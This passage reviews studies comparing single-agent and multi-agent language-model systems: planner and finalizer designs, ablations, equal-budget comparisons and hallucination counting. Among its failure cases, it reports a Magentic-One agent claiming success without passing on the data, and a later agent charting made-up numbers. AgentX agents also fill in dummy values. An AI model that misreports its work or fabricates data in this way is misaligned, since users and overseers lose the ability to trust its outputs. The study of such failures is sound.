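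The single model was also trained on the whole task, so that training alone does not explain the gain. The gain came from combining it with separate training for each role, and it depended on using the same user requests in both training stages. On tools not seen in training, α-UMi invented 0.45% of API names with the same requests. When the second stage used new requests, the rate was 2.32%, about the same as the single model's 2.26%.

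α-UMi also has three times as many parameters to store as the single model, and its models had extra training. The extra training probably explains little by itself, because the single model's errors on the training data almost stopped falling in a third round.

An invented API name is a failed tool call, but it doesn't necessarily lead to a false statement to the user. Rouge-L, which measures how much of the reference answer's wording appears in the system's answer, is the score that most directly reflects the summarizer's work. It barely improved on familiar tools and fell from 48.0 to 46.3 on unfamiliar ones. Shen and colleagues credit most of the improvement to separating the planner from the caller.

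### Replacing the team with one agent

The largest gain from dividing the work in these tests comes from a system that operates Android phones. Favreau, Lo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Multi-Agents Dream of Electric Screens?*, tested it on AndroidWorld, a benchmark of 116 tasks in 20 apps. Ordinary code checks on the device whether each task succeeded. The paper reports 100% success, counting a task as solved if the system completed it at least once in three attempts. The average success rate was 98.0%, and the system solved 94.0% of the tasks all three times.

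The ablations used an earlier version, which averaged 83.2% on the full benchmark. On a subset of 90 tasks, the results were:

- 79.4% for the full system, with separate agents for planning, tracking subgoals, monitoring the device, deciding and acting
- 53.3% for one agent with nearly all the same supporting mechanisms, such as checks on typed text
- 41.7% for one agent without those mechanisms

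Removing only the division therefore lowered performance by 26.1 points (95% interval 16.7 to 35.6). The effect is large, but its cause is less clear. Favreau and colleagues designed the system partly because they thought planning notes and execution logs interfere with each other when they share a context. Two AI judges then classified 105 failures of the bare single agent, and an author settled disagreements. Only 12 failures involved context management, and none of those were classified as interference between notes and logs. Misreading the screen accounted for 31 failures, and repeating the same failed action for 20. The multi-agent system may have gained from extra model calls and more specific prompts as well as from shorter contexts. It took 281 seconds per task, compared with 137 for the bare single agent.

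Success stayed at about 79% when a small model replaced the frontier model in every role except the one that decides what to do next. It fell to 10.0% when a small model took over that role too.

Splitting the work among agents did not help on short tasks. On 62 tasks with simple web widgets, a single agent with the supporting mechanisms succeeded 78.2% of the time and the full team 70.2%, a difference that could be due to chance. The team also took about two and a half times as long. This fits Anchan and Sen's model, in which handoffs are worthwhile only when a task is long enough.

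Most AndroidWorld tasks end with a change on the phone, so there is no answer to write. When the user does ask a question, a "goal verifier" must state the answer. It reads the request, the executed plan, recent notes from the agents and a fresh view of the screen. In the final version, it checks the agents' statements against evidence from the device, whereas the refund finalizer has no such evidence. However, removing the verifier from the earlier version lowered success by only 3.3 points, with an interval that included zero.

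A smaller comparison, *Decoupling Reasoning from Action* (Sompalle, 2026), gave a less favourable result for dividing the work. It tested three designs with GPT-4o on MCPBench, a benchmark of tool-use tasks. In the monolithic design, one agent planned, executed and kept the memory. In the partly split design, a planner and an executor shared a memory. In the fully decoupled design, the memory was a separate component that the planner and executor consulted only when needed. None of the three designs had a separate answer writer.

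The monolithic agent scored higher than the fully decoupled system on all five quality measures when the environment had few distractors. On ten-point scales, it scored 8.08 against 7.12 for filling in tool parameters and 7.80 against 6.94 for choosing tools. The grounding scores were almost equal, at 7.49 and 7.37. Each configuration had only 15 tasks, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. Sompalle suggests that GPT-4o used the raw execution record as extra reasoning. If so, hiding that record from a finalizer could lower the quality of its answers.

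Sompalle also concludes that separated roles do better with many distractors, meaning that their running time grows more slowly as distractors are added. Between 6 and 25 distractors, the monolithic agent's time rose from 71 to 231 seconds and the decoupled system's from 189 to 260. The monolithic agent was still faster at the heaviest load, and all three designs completed every task.

### Comparisons between whole frameworks

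Some developers compare their system with other frameworks instead of testing it with the planner or answer writer removed. *OctoTools* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a system with a planner, an executor and a separate "solution summarizer", which reads the full trajectory, including the commands, results and error messages. The ablations vary the number of steps, the set of tools and the underlying model, but leave the planner and the summarizer in place.

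With GPT-4o, OctoTools averaged 58.5% across 16 benchmarks, compared with 49.2% for the same model answering directly. When the only tool was another call to GPT-4o, the average was 53.4%, so nearly half of the gain did not depend on specialised tools. Lu and colleagues then gave three other frameworks the same model, tools, step limit and time limit. LangChain averaged 51.2% and OpenAI's function calling 51.0%, while Microsoft's AutoGen averaged 47.9%, below GPT-4o answering directly.

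These controls rule out better tools or a better model as the explanation for OctoTools' lead. They do not isolate the effect of dividing the labour, because the frameworks also differed in how much they used specialised tools. About 68% of OctoTools' tool calls went to specialised tools, compared with 11% to 23% for the other frameworks. Better tool descriptions, or prompts that encourage tool use, could account for part of this difference.

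Lu and colleagues also made tools fail at random with an explicit error message, this time with a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B. Average accuracy over ten tasks fell from 41.4% with no failures to 39.8% when 40% of calls failed, and to 35.3% when 60% did. Results varied by task. With only 10% of calls failing, accuracy on medical exam questions fell from 76% to 67%, while accuracy on GAIA, a test of general assistants, rose from 17.2% to 22.8%, though the rise is probably noise. The test did not include a single agent facing the same failures, so it cannot show whether the separate roles made OctoTools more tolerant of them.

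In a review of 200 OctoTools failures, 6% involved an incorrect final summary. Weak tools and poor plans were much more common, but an answer writer can evidently misreport a record even when given all of it.

*AgentX* (Tokal, Jha and colleagues, 2025) is closer to the strict architecture. One agent splits a task into stages, a planner writes the steps for each stage, and an executor carries them out. At the end of a stage, the executor summarises only the relevant results, and the next stage starts from that summary. In one run, the executor reduced 4,328 tokens of web content to a 429-token summary. In the last stage, the executor produces the output from these summaries and the results of its own tool calls.

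They compared AgentX with a ReAct agent and with Magentic-One, a Microsoft system whose agents also pass on accounts of their tool results. All three used GPT-4o-mini. With tools running on the local machine, the single ReAct agent completed every run. The systems with handoffs did not:

| Task | ReAct | AgentX | Magentic-One |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search the web and write a summary | 100% | 80% | 75% |
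| Plot the share prices of three companies | 100% | 66% | 42% |

Tokal and colleagues give two reasons for ReAct's success. It kept everything in one context, so it needed no handoffs, and it could keep trying for up to 25 rounds, while AgentX had no dedicated way to recover from a failure. The comparison does not separate the two reasons, so AgentX might have caught up with better retries. On web search, AgentX used 62% fewer input tokens than ReAct, and a grading model gave the summaries from all three systems similar quality scores.

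The individual failures tell us more about handoffs. In the share-price task, Magentic-One's finance agent often retrieved the data but told the next agent only, "I have successfully retrieved the data for the stocks". The next agent then drew a chart from made-up numbers and left a code comment saying to replace them with the actual data. The equivalent failure in the refund system would be for the summarizer to write "policy: retrieved" and leave out the policy. An empty field would have been safer because it would have shown that something was missing.

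In other runs, the finance agent passed on only a small part of the price history. Tokal and colleagues counted those runs as successes because they produced a chart, although the chart got a lower accuracy score. AgentX avoided the problem on this task by passing on the entire tool output, so it saved nothing by summarising. It had a similar fault in another task, where the planner sometimes omitted the path to a downloaded paper and the executor filled in a dummy value.

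### Changing what the answer writer reads

*Analyzing Information Sharing and Coordination in Multi-Agent Planning* comes closest to a decisive ablation. It compares two versions of its travel planner's plan compiler, the agent that writes the itinerary. One version read the user's request and the expert agents' conversation, so the only search results it received were those the experts mentioned. The other also read a notebook that automatically stored the experts' search results. Both versions used GPT-4o, and the agents spoke in the same fixed order.

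With the notebook, the share of itineraries that met every constraint rose from 1.25% to 5.00%. All the pass rates are multiples of 1.25%, which suggests a test of 80 trips and a rise from one success to four. The share of users' individual requirements that the plans met rose from 12.9% to 39.8%, which is stronger evidence.

Without the notebook, 17.5% of the plans named at least one place, flight or other item that was not in the database. Adding it cut such errors by 18% overall and by more than half for flight numbers. Many errors remained, even though the notebook gave the compiler the correct names.

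The notebook held the search results themselves, and without it the compiler had to rely on the experts' own accounts. The test therefore shows a benefit from giving the answer writer more of the record. It does not show that a consolidated state helps, although the notebook is a structured record that sits between the tools and the answer writer. Dividing the work did not by itself raise the pass rate. Without the notebook, the multi-agent system passed 1.25% of the time, the same as a single GPT-4o agent.

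### Typed fields in structural engineering

Typed fields can work well when the developer knows in advance exactly what the last step will need. Geng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Novel Multi-Agent Architecture to Reduce Hallucinations of Large Language Models*, use them in a system that turns a written description of a building frame into a script for structural-analysis software. One agent extracts the dimensions, supports and loads into named fields, and another plans the construction storey by storey. Other agents work out the coordinates of the joints, the beams and columns between them, and the loads on each. The last agents translate these fields into code.

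In ten runs on each of 20 frames, the system was right every time on 18 frames and nine times on the other two, or in 198 of 200 runs. The baseline, an older system by the same researchers, fell to 60% accuracy on some of the larger frames.

The older system also had several specialised agents, so the comparison is between two multi-agent designs. The older pipeline ran entirely on Llama-3.3 70B, while the new one uses the larger GPT-OSS 120B for the agents that do the harder reasoning. Geng and colleagues separately tested which model suits which agent, but the headline improvement still combines the effects of changing the architecture and the models.

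The new system also has rules written by engineers for five types of construction step, and ordinary code that checks the intermediate results. The code compares the numbers of bays and storeys in the plan with those in the extracted description, and looks for duplicate or unconnected parts. If a check fails, the agents try again, up to five times. These checks could explain much of the improvement, and a developer could add similar ones to a single agent. They catch inconsistencies better than wrong facts. If the first agent recorded a span of six metres as five, the later agents could build a consistent frame with the wrong span.

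"Hallucination" in the title covers any error that leads to a wrong structural model. The test measures whether the finished model is correct and does not count false or unsupported statements, so it provides little evidence on whether a finalizer writing prose would make fewer such statements.

### What developers' own tests can separate

A developer's ablation can show that a part matters to a particular system on particular tasks. The reason is harder to identify, because removing a part usually changes several other things as well.

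| System | What the answer writer reads | What the developers compared it with | What else differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReWOO | Question, plan and all evidence | ReAct with the same tools | The planner could not react to results |
| α-UMi | Full trajectory | One model trained on the whole task | Number of parameters and extra role training |
| AndroidWorld system | Request, plan, recent notes and current screen | One agent with nearly the same mechanisms | Prompts and number of model calls |
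| OctoTools | Full trajectory | Other frameworks with the same model and tools | Prompts and how often each used the tools |
| AgentX | Summaries of earlier stages and its own tool results | ReAct and Magentic-One | Ability to retry |
| Travel planner | Request and conversation, with or without search results | The same system without the notebook | Length of the compiler's input |
| Structural modelling | Typed fields | An older multi-agent pipeline | Models, engineers' rules, code checks and retries |

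The most obvious problem with comparing a team of agents to the single agent it replaces is that the team usually makes more model calls. Some of its advantage may come from these extra chances to reason about the task. Comparisons at equal compute address this directly.

Prompts are harder to equalise. Developers spend months improving the instructions for their own system and much less time on the baseline. Small changes in wording can matter a great deal. When Tokal and colleagues prepared their web-search task, none of the three systems used a tool for reading web pages until the team added a sentence to its description explaining when to use it, after which all three did. A single agent may perform badly simply because its prompt lacks a sentence like that.

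Removing parts one at a time can also hide their value. In the AndroidWorld system, removing any one of six supporting mechanisms made no significant difference, yet together they added 11.7 points to a single agent's success rate. When two mechanisms catch the same errors, removing one has little effect if the other remains. For the same reason, a finalizer's access to raw tool results could look unimportant if the planner already repeats every failed lookup.

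Developers can test the finalizer with less compute and fewer confounds by reusing stored runs. They can take the plan and tool results from a completed run and call only the finalizer again, once with the full trajectory and once with the consolidated state. Because the planning, the tools and the number of calls are identical, any consistent difference in false claims or omissions comes from the finalizer's input.

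## Single agents and multi-agent systems compared at equal cost

Extra reasoning tends to raise accuracy however a developer organises it, so comparing a team of agents with a single agent that reasons less can mislead. Tran and Kiela tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on FRAMES, a set of questions that each require several facts. A single agent got 60.0% right when limited to 500 thinking tokens (tokens generated while reasoning, before the answer) and 69.2% when limited to 10,000. A group of agents that answered separately, with a judge choosing among their answers, got 71.9% with the same 10,000-token limit. Most of the group's 12-point lead over the 500-token agent therefore came from the higher limit.

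The comparison also depends on which cost the researchers equalise. *TCSAlgBench* (2026), a benchmark of 398 research-level proof problems in theoretical computer science, compares designs that make matching numbers of calls to GPT-5.5. In one run, agents that discussed each problem as a whole solved 15.1%, and agents that first split it into parts solved 18.3%, but splitting used about twice as many input tokens and four times as many output tokens. The most expensive design, in which agents also did the planning, solved 18.1% and used about 60 million input tokens per problem. Five runs of the discussion without splitting would use about as many input tokens, and together they solved 21.1%. A verifier checked every proof, so a user could tell which run had succeeded. For tasks with such a check, repeating a simple method may be a better use of money than dividing the work.

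### Equal thinking budgets

Tran and Kiela's theoretical argument for a single agent that reads the full context assumes that the agent reads it perfectly. To see how real models behave, they tested Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro and two models with downloadable weights, Qwen3-30B-A3B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B. They used FRAMES and "four-hop" questions from the MuSiQue dataset, each of which requires a chain of four facts. The prompts supplied no documents or tools, so the models had to rely on what they had learned in training.

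The single agent received the whole thinking budget in one call. Five multi-agent designs had the same total limit. The sequential design comes closest to an architecture with a finalizer:

- A planner breaks the question into as few steps as possible, without answering it.
- One worker handles each step, with an equal share of the budget. It reads the question, the plan and the earlier workers' outputs.
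- An aggregator writes the answer from the question and the workers' outputs. Its prompt tells it not to solve the question itself.

The aggregator never sees the workers' reasoning, only what they chose to pass on. In the debate design, two agents answer and criticise each other before a judge picks an answer. These are the average accuracies across the four models and two question sets:

| Limit on thinking tokens | Single agent | Sequential | Debate |
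|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 37.0% |
| 500 | 39.0% | 37.6% | 38.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.8% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 38.9% | 40.3% |
| 5,000 | 42.7% | 38.6% | 42.0% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.0% |

With limits of 1,000 tokens or more, the sequential design scored 3 to 4 points below the single agent. Debate almost matched the single agent but used more tokens, which was possible because agents don't have to use the full limit. With Qwen3 on FRAMES and a limit of 10,000, debate used 4,061 thinking tokens per question and the single agent used 1,307.

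Debate was sometimes clearly better than the standard single agent. With Gemini 2.5 Pro on MuSiQue and a limit of 5,000, debate scored 47.0% and the single agent 41.9%. But a single agent scored 45.5% when its prompt also asked it to compare several interpretations of the question, and its confidence interval overlaps with debate's. Much of debate's advantage there may have come from prompting the model to think for longer.

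Tran and Kiela also removed the limit and ran five versions of Gemini on MuSiQue. The single agent beat the sequential design by 3.9 points with Gemini 2 Flash and by no more than 0.3 points with the other four. With Gemini 3 Pro Preview, the newest, the single agent scored 49.1% and the sequential design 48.9%. With the stronger models and no limit, the handoffs did not help and did little harm on these questions.

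### When 100 tokens are not 100 tokens

The multi-agent lead at the smallest budget is partly an artifact of unequal token use. Google describes Gemini's thinking budget as a guide, and the model can exceed it. When Tran and Kiela requested 100 tokens from Gemini 2.5 Pro on FRAMES, the single agent used 84 by the API's count and scored 36.8%, while the sequential system used 281 and scored 65.4%. On the two open-weight models, where both systems stopped at about 100 tokens, the sequential system led by only 2 points on average.

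The API's token counts are unreliable. With Gemini 2.5 Flash on FRAMES at the smallest budget, the API counted 73 thinking tokens for the sequential system and 89 for the single agent, but the sequential system's visible reasoning was 527 words long and the single agent's was 138. On MuSiQue with a limit of 10,000 tokens, the API counted 1,687 thinking tokens for the single Flash agent, whose visible reasoning was only 251 words, or roughly 359 tokens. Tran and Kiela could therefore match only the budgets they requested from Gemini, not the amount of reasoning it did.

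The comparison is more reliable for the open-weight models. With these models and a limit of 1,000 tokens, the single agent averaged 34.2% and the sequential design 29.1%, and the single agent did not use noticeably more tokens on either question set.

Models may also have memorised some of the questions. To check this, Tran and Kiela had a model reword the MuSiQue questions thoroughly. At 1,000 tokens, Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy rose from 33.1% to 35.8% as a single agent and from 28.7% to 30.8% in the sequential design. The single agent remained more accurate after the rewording, though the rise in both scores is hard to interpret.

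### Correct answers that got lost

For a system with a finalizer, the most useful part of the study is its analysis of the questions that only one design got right. On MuSiQue with Gemini 2.5 Flash, only the single agent was right on 124 questions, and only the sequential system on 72. In 23 of the 124, the correct answer appeared in the sequential system's reasoning but not in its final answer. The single agent lost a correct answer this way in 9 of the 72. With Qwen3, the sequential system lost a correct answer this way in 28% of the questions that only the single agent got right.

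Tran and Kiela did not establish which agent lost the answer. A worker might have rejected it or left it out of its output, or the aggregator might have ignored it. In those 124 cases, the sequential system mentioned nearly twice as many people, places and other entities as the single agent, and Tran and Kiela think it tended to drift away from the question. But this breadth sometimes helped. In the 72 cases that only the sequential system got right, the correct answer appeared in its reasoning 42% of the time, compared with 12.5% for the single agent.

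### Corrupting the reasoning

A team could still win if the single agent makes poor use of its context. To test this, Tran and Kiela let Qwen3 reason for up to 1,000 tokens about each MuSiQue question, damaged the text of that reasoning, and then had the model write its output from the damaged version. They deleted words, masked them, replaced tokens with random ones or inserted irrelevant sentences. Replacement produced the clearest reversal:

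| Share of tokens replaced | Single agent | Sequential |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 24.3% | 21.7% |
| 50% | 23.1% | 22.3% |
| 70% | 20.0% | 22.5% |

The sequential design also led when 70% of the words were masked, by 23.1% to 22.0%. The single agent still led when 70% of the words were deleted or 30 irrelevant sentences were inserted.

Tran and Kiela suggest that a structured pipeline can filter out or stabilise corrupted reasoning. A simpler possibility is that heavy corruption removed most of the useful reasoning, which left a comparison between several short attempts and one. With 70% of its reasoning replaced, the single agent scored 20.0%, the same as with a budget of only 100 tokens. The sequential design scored 22.5% under the same corruption and 22.0% with the 100-token budget. The messages between agents were also undamaged, so each worker started from clean text.

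The test damaged the model's own thoughts, not its input, so it has little bearing on a finalizer that must choose between a summary and a long, messy tool log. Anchan and Sen's ledger experiment, in which a single agent failed more often as its record grew, is closer to that situation.

### A controlled study of five architectures

Questions answered from memory leave out tool use, which is where many developers divide the work. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared architectures on tasks that require repeated interaction with tools or an environment. The revised study appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* as *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (2026). It covers 260 configurations, each a combination of one of nine models, one of six benchmarks and one of five architectures:

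- Single: one agent does everything in one continuous record.
- Independent: several agents work separately, and an aggregator joins their outputs without comparing them.
- Centralised: an orchestrator delegates to workers, reviews their outputs and combines them.
- Decentralised: agents exchange messages directly and try to reach a consensus.
- Hybrid: an orchestrator directs workers who can also talk to each other.

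The centralised system is closest to the planner-finalizer design. Its orchestrator depends on the workers' reports, but it plans the work as well as combining the results, so unlike a strict finalizer it can ask a worker to look again.

Average success rates varied enormously by task. Some of the rates for independent agents below are calculated from published percentage changes:

| Benchmark | Task | Single | Centralised | Independent |
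|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance-Agent | Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | About 55% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Finding facts across web pages | 31.8% | 31.9% | About 21% |
| WorkBench | Office tasks with 16 tools | 62.9% | 62.1% | About 56% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing software bugs | 52.2% | 50.6% | 44.4% |
| Terminal-Bench | Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 27.8% | 35.0% |
| PlanCraft | Crafting items in Minecraft | 56.8% | 28.2% | 17.0% |

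The decentralised design did slightly better than the single agent on web search (34.7%) and office tasks (66.4%). The hybrid was the best team on PlanCraft but reached only 34.6%.

Kim and colleagues read the run records to explain the contrast between finance and PlanCraft. In finance, separate agents could study news and regulation, company filings, and the effect on operations in parallel. A single agent worked through the same sources in sequence and covered them less thoroughly. Crafting an item in PlanCraft might take three moves: look up the recipe, place the materials and craft. The centralised system assigned the recipe, the inventory and the crafting to separate agents, although the lookup was instantaneous and every agent could already see the inventory. As a result, it used its budget on messages about a task that one agent could do alone.

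It is less clear that the budgets were equal. Kim and colleagues say they matched the systems' maximum iterations and total reasoning tokens, but their listed settings allow the single agent 10 iterations and the three centralised workers up to 45 in total. The single agent averaged 7.2 turns per run and the centralised system 27.7, and the single agent achieved about three times as many successes per token. Extra computation may therefore explain part of the gain in finance, but it can't explain the losses on PlanCraft.

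### What "17 times more errors" means

The study's best-known figure is that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for a centralised system. *Towards a science of scaling agent systems* (Kim and Liu, 2026), a Google article about the study's first version, described this as the rate at which one agent's mistake spreads to the final result. The study's latest version distinguishes two measures, and neither exactly matches that description.

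The task-level measure compares failure rates:

A_task = (1 − P_team) / (1 − P_single)

where P is the share of tasks that a system completes. Kim and colleagues put it at about 1.1 to 1.3. On the four original benchmarks, independent agents failed on 63.0% of tasks and single agents on 53.4%, which gives a ratio of 1.18. For the centralised system the same calculation gives 1.01.

The larger numbers come from the trace-level measure, which estimates the extra computation caused by coordination failures between agents. It is 1.0 for a single agent by definition, 4.4 for centralised systems, 5.1 for hybrid, 7.8 for decentralised and 17.2 for independent. Because the measure concerns computation, 17.2 does not mean 17 times as many wrong answers. The definition is also an odd fit for independent agents, because they exchange no messages and the study records no coordination failures among them.

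The breakdown by error type is more relevant to finalizers. Context omission, the failure to use facts that the system had already established, occurred at a rate of 15.8% to 25.2% at baseline, 24.1% for independent agents, 11.2% for decentralised systems and 8.3% for centralised ones. Kim and colleagues attribute the improvement to the orchestrator, which combines and checks the workers' findings. Merely joining the outputs gave no such benefit. Coordination failures, such as misunderstood messages and conflicting assignments, occurred at a rate of 12.4% in the hybrid system, against 1.8% in the centralised one.

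### The 45% threshold

Kim and colleagues found that the best predictor of whether a team will help is how well a single agent already does. Additional agents are unlikely to help once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks. This figure comes from a regression in which the main terms for adding agents are proportional to

0.040 − 0.236P

Here P is the single agent's success rate, measured in standard deviations above the average. The expression reaches zero at P = 0.17, which corresponds to a success rate of about 45%. The 0.040 estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from −0.074 to 0.155, so the true crossing point could be well above or below 45%.

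In 94% of the model-and-benchmark combinations on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, the threshold correctly predicted whether teams would help, though those tests used only 20 tasks per configuration. In finance, OpenAI's models averaged 46.5% as single agents, just above the threshold, yet rose to 79% in a centralised system. Teams can also do worse than a single agent that scores below the threshold, as the centralised system did on Terminal-Bench. Some of the relationship between a single agent's score and the gain from a team is arithmetic, because an agent that already succeeds 90% of the time can gain at most 10 points.

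The claims became more modest as the study grew:

| | First version | Latest version |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | 180 configurations, four benchmarks | 260 configurations, six benchmarks |
| Variation predicted in held-out configurations (R²) | 0.513 | 0.373, or 0.413 with a capability score based on the tasks themselves |
| Extra cost of coordination when there are many tools | A main finding, coefficient −0.330 | Coefficient −0.096, no longer significant once the analysis allows for similarities within each benchmark |
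| The 45% threshold | A quantitative scaling principle | A practical selection rule, not a universal principle |

Most of the remaining predictive power comes from the model's general capability, the number of tools and the number of agents, not from measures of coordination. A simpler regression that uses only those three variables has an R² of 0.360.

Both versions report that the full regression picks the best architecture in 87% of held-out configurations, all from benchmarks used to fit it. It did worse with newer models. When Kim and colleagues applied it to GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash on BrowseComp-Plus, it predicted that the hybrid system would be best for all three, but a centralised or decentralised system did better each time. A developer deciding whether to divide a task would learn more from running a single agent on it first than from the regression.

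### Handoffs that preserve a correct answer

Average success rates don't show which agent in a chain made a mistake. *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (Barrak, 2025) recorded the answer at every stage of a three-agent chain. The "planner" in this study proposes an answer rather than a plan. An executor reads the question and the planner's answer, then gives its own. A critic reads both answers and gives the final one. All the questions were multiple choice, covering logic (LogiQA), Python programs (PythonIO) and standardised exams (AGIEval).

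Barrak compared simple chains, which passed on only the question and the current one-letter answer, with "accountable" ones, which validated each output and passed it on in a consistent format. The planner's error rates in the accountable chains are more revealing next to those of the same model working alone:

| Model | AGIEval, planner / alone | PythonIO, planner / alone | LogiQA, planner / alone |
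|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.4% / 7.6% | 0.8% / 0.8% | 15.2% / 15.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13.4% / 41.8% | 3.9% / 46.5% | 22.0% / 20.5% |
| GPT-4o | 40.5% / 56.3% | 11.0% / 30.7% | 28.6% / 32.5% |

Barrak credits the structured handoff with large gains, including a rise from 61.4% to 97.6% on PythonIO for a chain of three Claude agents. But Claude was already right 96.1% of the time as the planner, before any handoff, compared with 53.5% when it worked alone. The planner's prompt or output format probably explains most of this gain, and a developer could give the same prompt to a single agent.

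The later agents corrected some wrong answers and spoiled a few correct ones:

| Model | Executor repaired | Executor harmed | Critic repaired | Critic harmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.27% | 0.25% | 2.66% | 0.25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 10.01% | 0.25% | 3.04% | 1.90% |
| GPT-4o | 2.28% | 1.33% | 5.20% | 0.89% |

These rates appear to be shares of all the questions an agent handled, not of the wrong answers it received. They also depend on the agent before it. Claude's repair rate as executor is high partly because it followed GPT-4o in one chain, and GPT-4o gave it far more errors to correct than Gemini would have. Even so, every model repaired answers more often than it harmed them in both roles.

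Barrak concludes that errors compound in unstructured chains until accuracy falls below that of a competent single model. This holds when the single model is Gemini, the strongest of the three, but a simple chain of three copies of GPT-4o or of Claude did at least slightly better than one copy on every benchmark. Accuracy fell most when a weaker model came last. On PythonIO, Gemini alone scored 99.2%. A simple chain from Gemini to Claude to GPT-4o scored 71.7%, close to GPT-4o's 69.3% alone, while the reverse order scored 99.2%. GPT-4o had evidently replaced correct answers with its own. With the structured handoff, the chain ending in GPT-4o also scored 99.2%. The problem was milder on AGIEval, where the simple chain ending in GPT-4o kept most of Gemini's correct answers and scored 87.1%.

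A finalizer can do the same damage if its reply departs from the consolidated state. A developer can reduce the risk by telling the finalizer which fields it may not change, or by having ordinary code copy those fields into the reply.

The accountable chains cost about two to three times as much as single models and took roughly eight to ten times as long. Three Gemini agents in an accountable chain scored 1.1 points higher than one Gemini agent on AGIEval and 0.7 points higher on LogiQA, but no higher on PythonIO.

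### When dividing the work pays

The clearest gains came from tasks with parts that agents could work on independently, as in financial analysis. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team draws a similar distinction from using groups of agents to search for software bugs. If one agent misses a bug, the others' work doesn't suffer, but coordination becomes much harder when agents build on one another's results. The refund question is mostly sequential, but a question about returns on ten different products would suit several executors better.

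A task that can be divided among agents still has to be divided well. In *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage*, Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues (2026) examined frameworks that design multi-agent systems automatically and found no consistent improvement with GPT-4o or the open-weight GPT-OSS. A single GPT-5 agent that sampled several chains of reasoning and took the most common answer beat the most sophisticated GPT-4o systems with less than half the tokens. This comparison changes both the model and the architecture, but many developers do have to choose between a better model and a more elaborate system. On one of the study's datasets, systems designed by experts performed better and were more cost-effective than the automatic ones. Jwalapuram and colleagues found that the automatic designs added useless complexity.

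A team can also help more when the single agent succeeds on fewer than about half of the tasks, or when its record has grown too long for it to read reliably. If a single agent already does well on short records, a separate finalizer has to be justified by other benefits, such as a state that developers can inspect or lower spending on input tokens.

All of these studies score whether the system answered correctly or completed the task, and none counts unsupported claims. Barrak's study used a multiple-choice format, so agents couldn't say that they didn't know. Tran and Kiela scored an admission of ignorance as a wrong answer, as in ReWOO's tool-failure test. A sequential system that scores 4 points below a single agent could therefore make more or fewer false statements than the single agent, depending on how often each declines to answer.

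## Direct measurements of hallucination in multi-agent systems

A few studies have counted false or unsupported statements directly, including those in the reasoning behind a correct answer. In the most careful study, teams of agents usually got more answers right than a single agent, but they reduced hallucination for only one of four models. No study tested a finalizer that reads only a consolidated state, although one changed the model that writes the answer and kept the earlier steps the same.

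### Counting claims

Most of these studies use a similar procedure. A model splits the text into atomic claims, which are short statements of one fact each. A judge, usually another model, compares each claim with a reference such as a source document. The hallucination rate is the share of claims that fail this comparison. Researchers then have people label a sample of the claims to check whether the judge is reliable.

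Suppose the finalizer in the refund example writes, "Order 4417 came to 240 dollars. Our policy allows returns within 30 days, so you will receive a full refund." The reply contains three claims, and the full trajectory supports only the amount, so the hallucination rate is 67%. If the reply also repeated two other facts from the record, the rate would fall to 40%, even though the same two claims would still be unsupported.

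The results also depend on how a model splits the text into claims. The splitting rules in *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026) require each claim to keep its conditions, so "refundable if unopened" must not become "refundable". They also filter out speculative statements, so "you may be able to get a refund" would not count as a claim.

Researchers must also decide how to count claims that no reference can confirm or refute. *HalluHard* (2026), a benchmark of multi-turn conversations, divides the number of hallucinated claims by the number of verifiable ones. Other studies count every unverifiable claim as a fabrication, which inflates the rate when the reference is incomplete. Two postgraduates labelled about 120 claims from ten responses to check the judge in *HalluHard*.

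Agents in multi-agent systems discuss each other's mistakes, which creates another difficulty in measuring hallucination. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (Rodrigues, 2026) re-examined an experiment in which three agents planned a trip and one had instructions naming the wrong city. When the agents could read each other's full outputs, the measured hallucination rate rose from 28.9% to 55.4%. But the judge had flagged any mention of a wrong value, including sentences like "the booking record lists Lisbon, but the task says Barcelona".

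Rodrigues had three other models relabel the outputs, separating values that an agent asserted from values that it attributed to someone else. Under the new labels, sharing outputs changed the rate of false assertions by −2.1 percentage points (95% interval −4.6 to 0.4). When the same models counted every mention, including attributed values, the rate rose by 20.0 points. Rodrigues therefore withdrew an earlier claim that sharing outputs spreads hallucinations. People have not yet checked the new labels, and later runs gave mixed results.

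Such a judge would penalise a finalizer for writing "one record shows 240 dollars and another shows 204", which may be the most honest reply available. The judge could also make a strict architecture look better than it is. When agents exchanged only summaries, they had less chance to report each other's errors, and attributed errors rose by less than 2 points.

### Four systems, four models and three clinical tasks

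Jang, Joshi and Yu (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Reduce Hallucination in Clinical Tasks?*, measured task performance and hallucination in the same outputs. They compared four systems:

- Single agent: one model answers in one call.
- Panel: a diagnostician, a pharmacist and a general fact-checker answer separately. A moderator writes the answer, keeping only conclusions that at least two of them support.
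- Debate: three agents exchange and revise their answers over two rounds, and an aggregator combines their final positions.
- Hierarchical: three agents propose answers, three more write improved answers after reading the proposals, and an aggregator combines the improved answers.

All agents in a system used the same model, which was GPT-5.4-mini, DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, Qwen3-32B or the much smaller Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Each combination of system and model handled 200 items from each of three tasks. In MedExpQA, the system answers medical exam questions. In EHRNoteQA, it answers questions about a patient's discharge notes. In MIMIC-DI, it looks for statements in a discharge summary that the doctor's account of the hospital stay doesn't support, and gives reasons.

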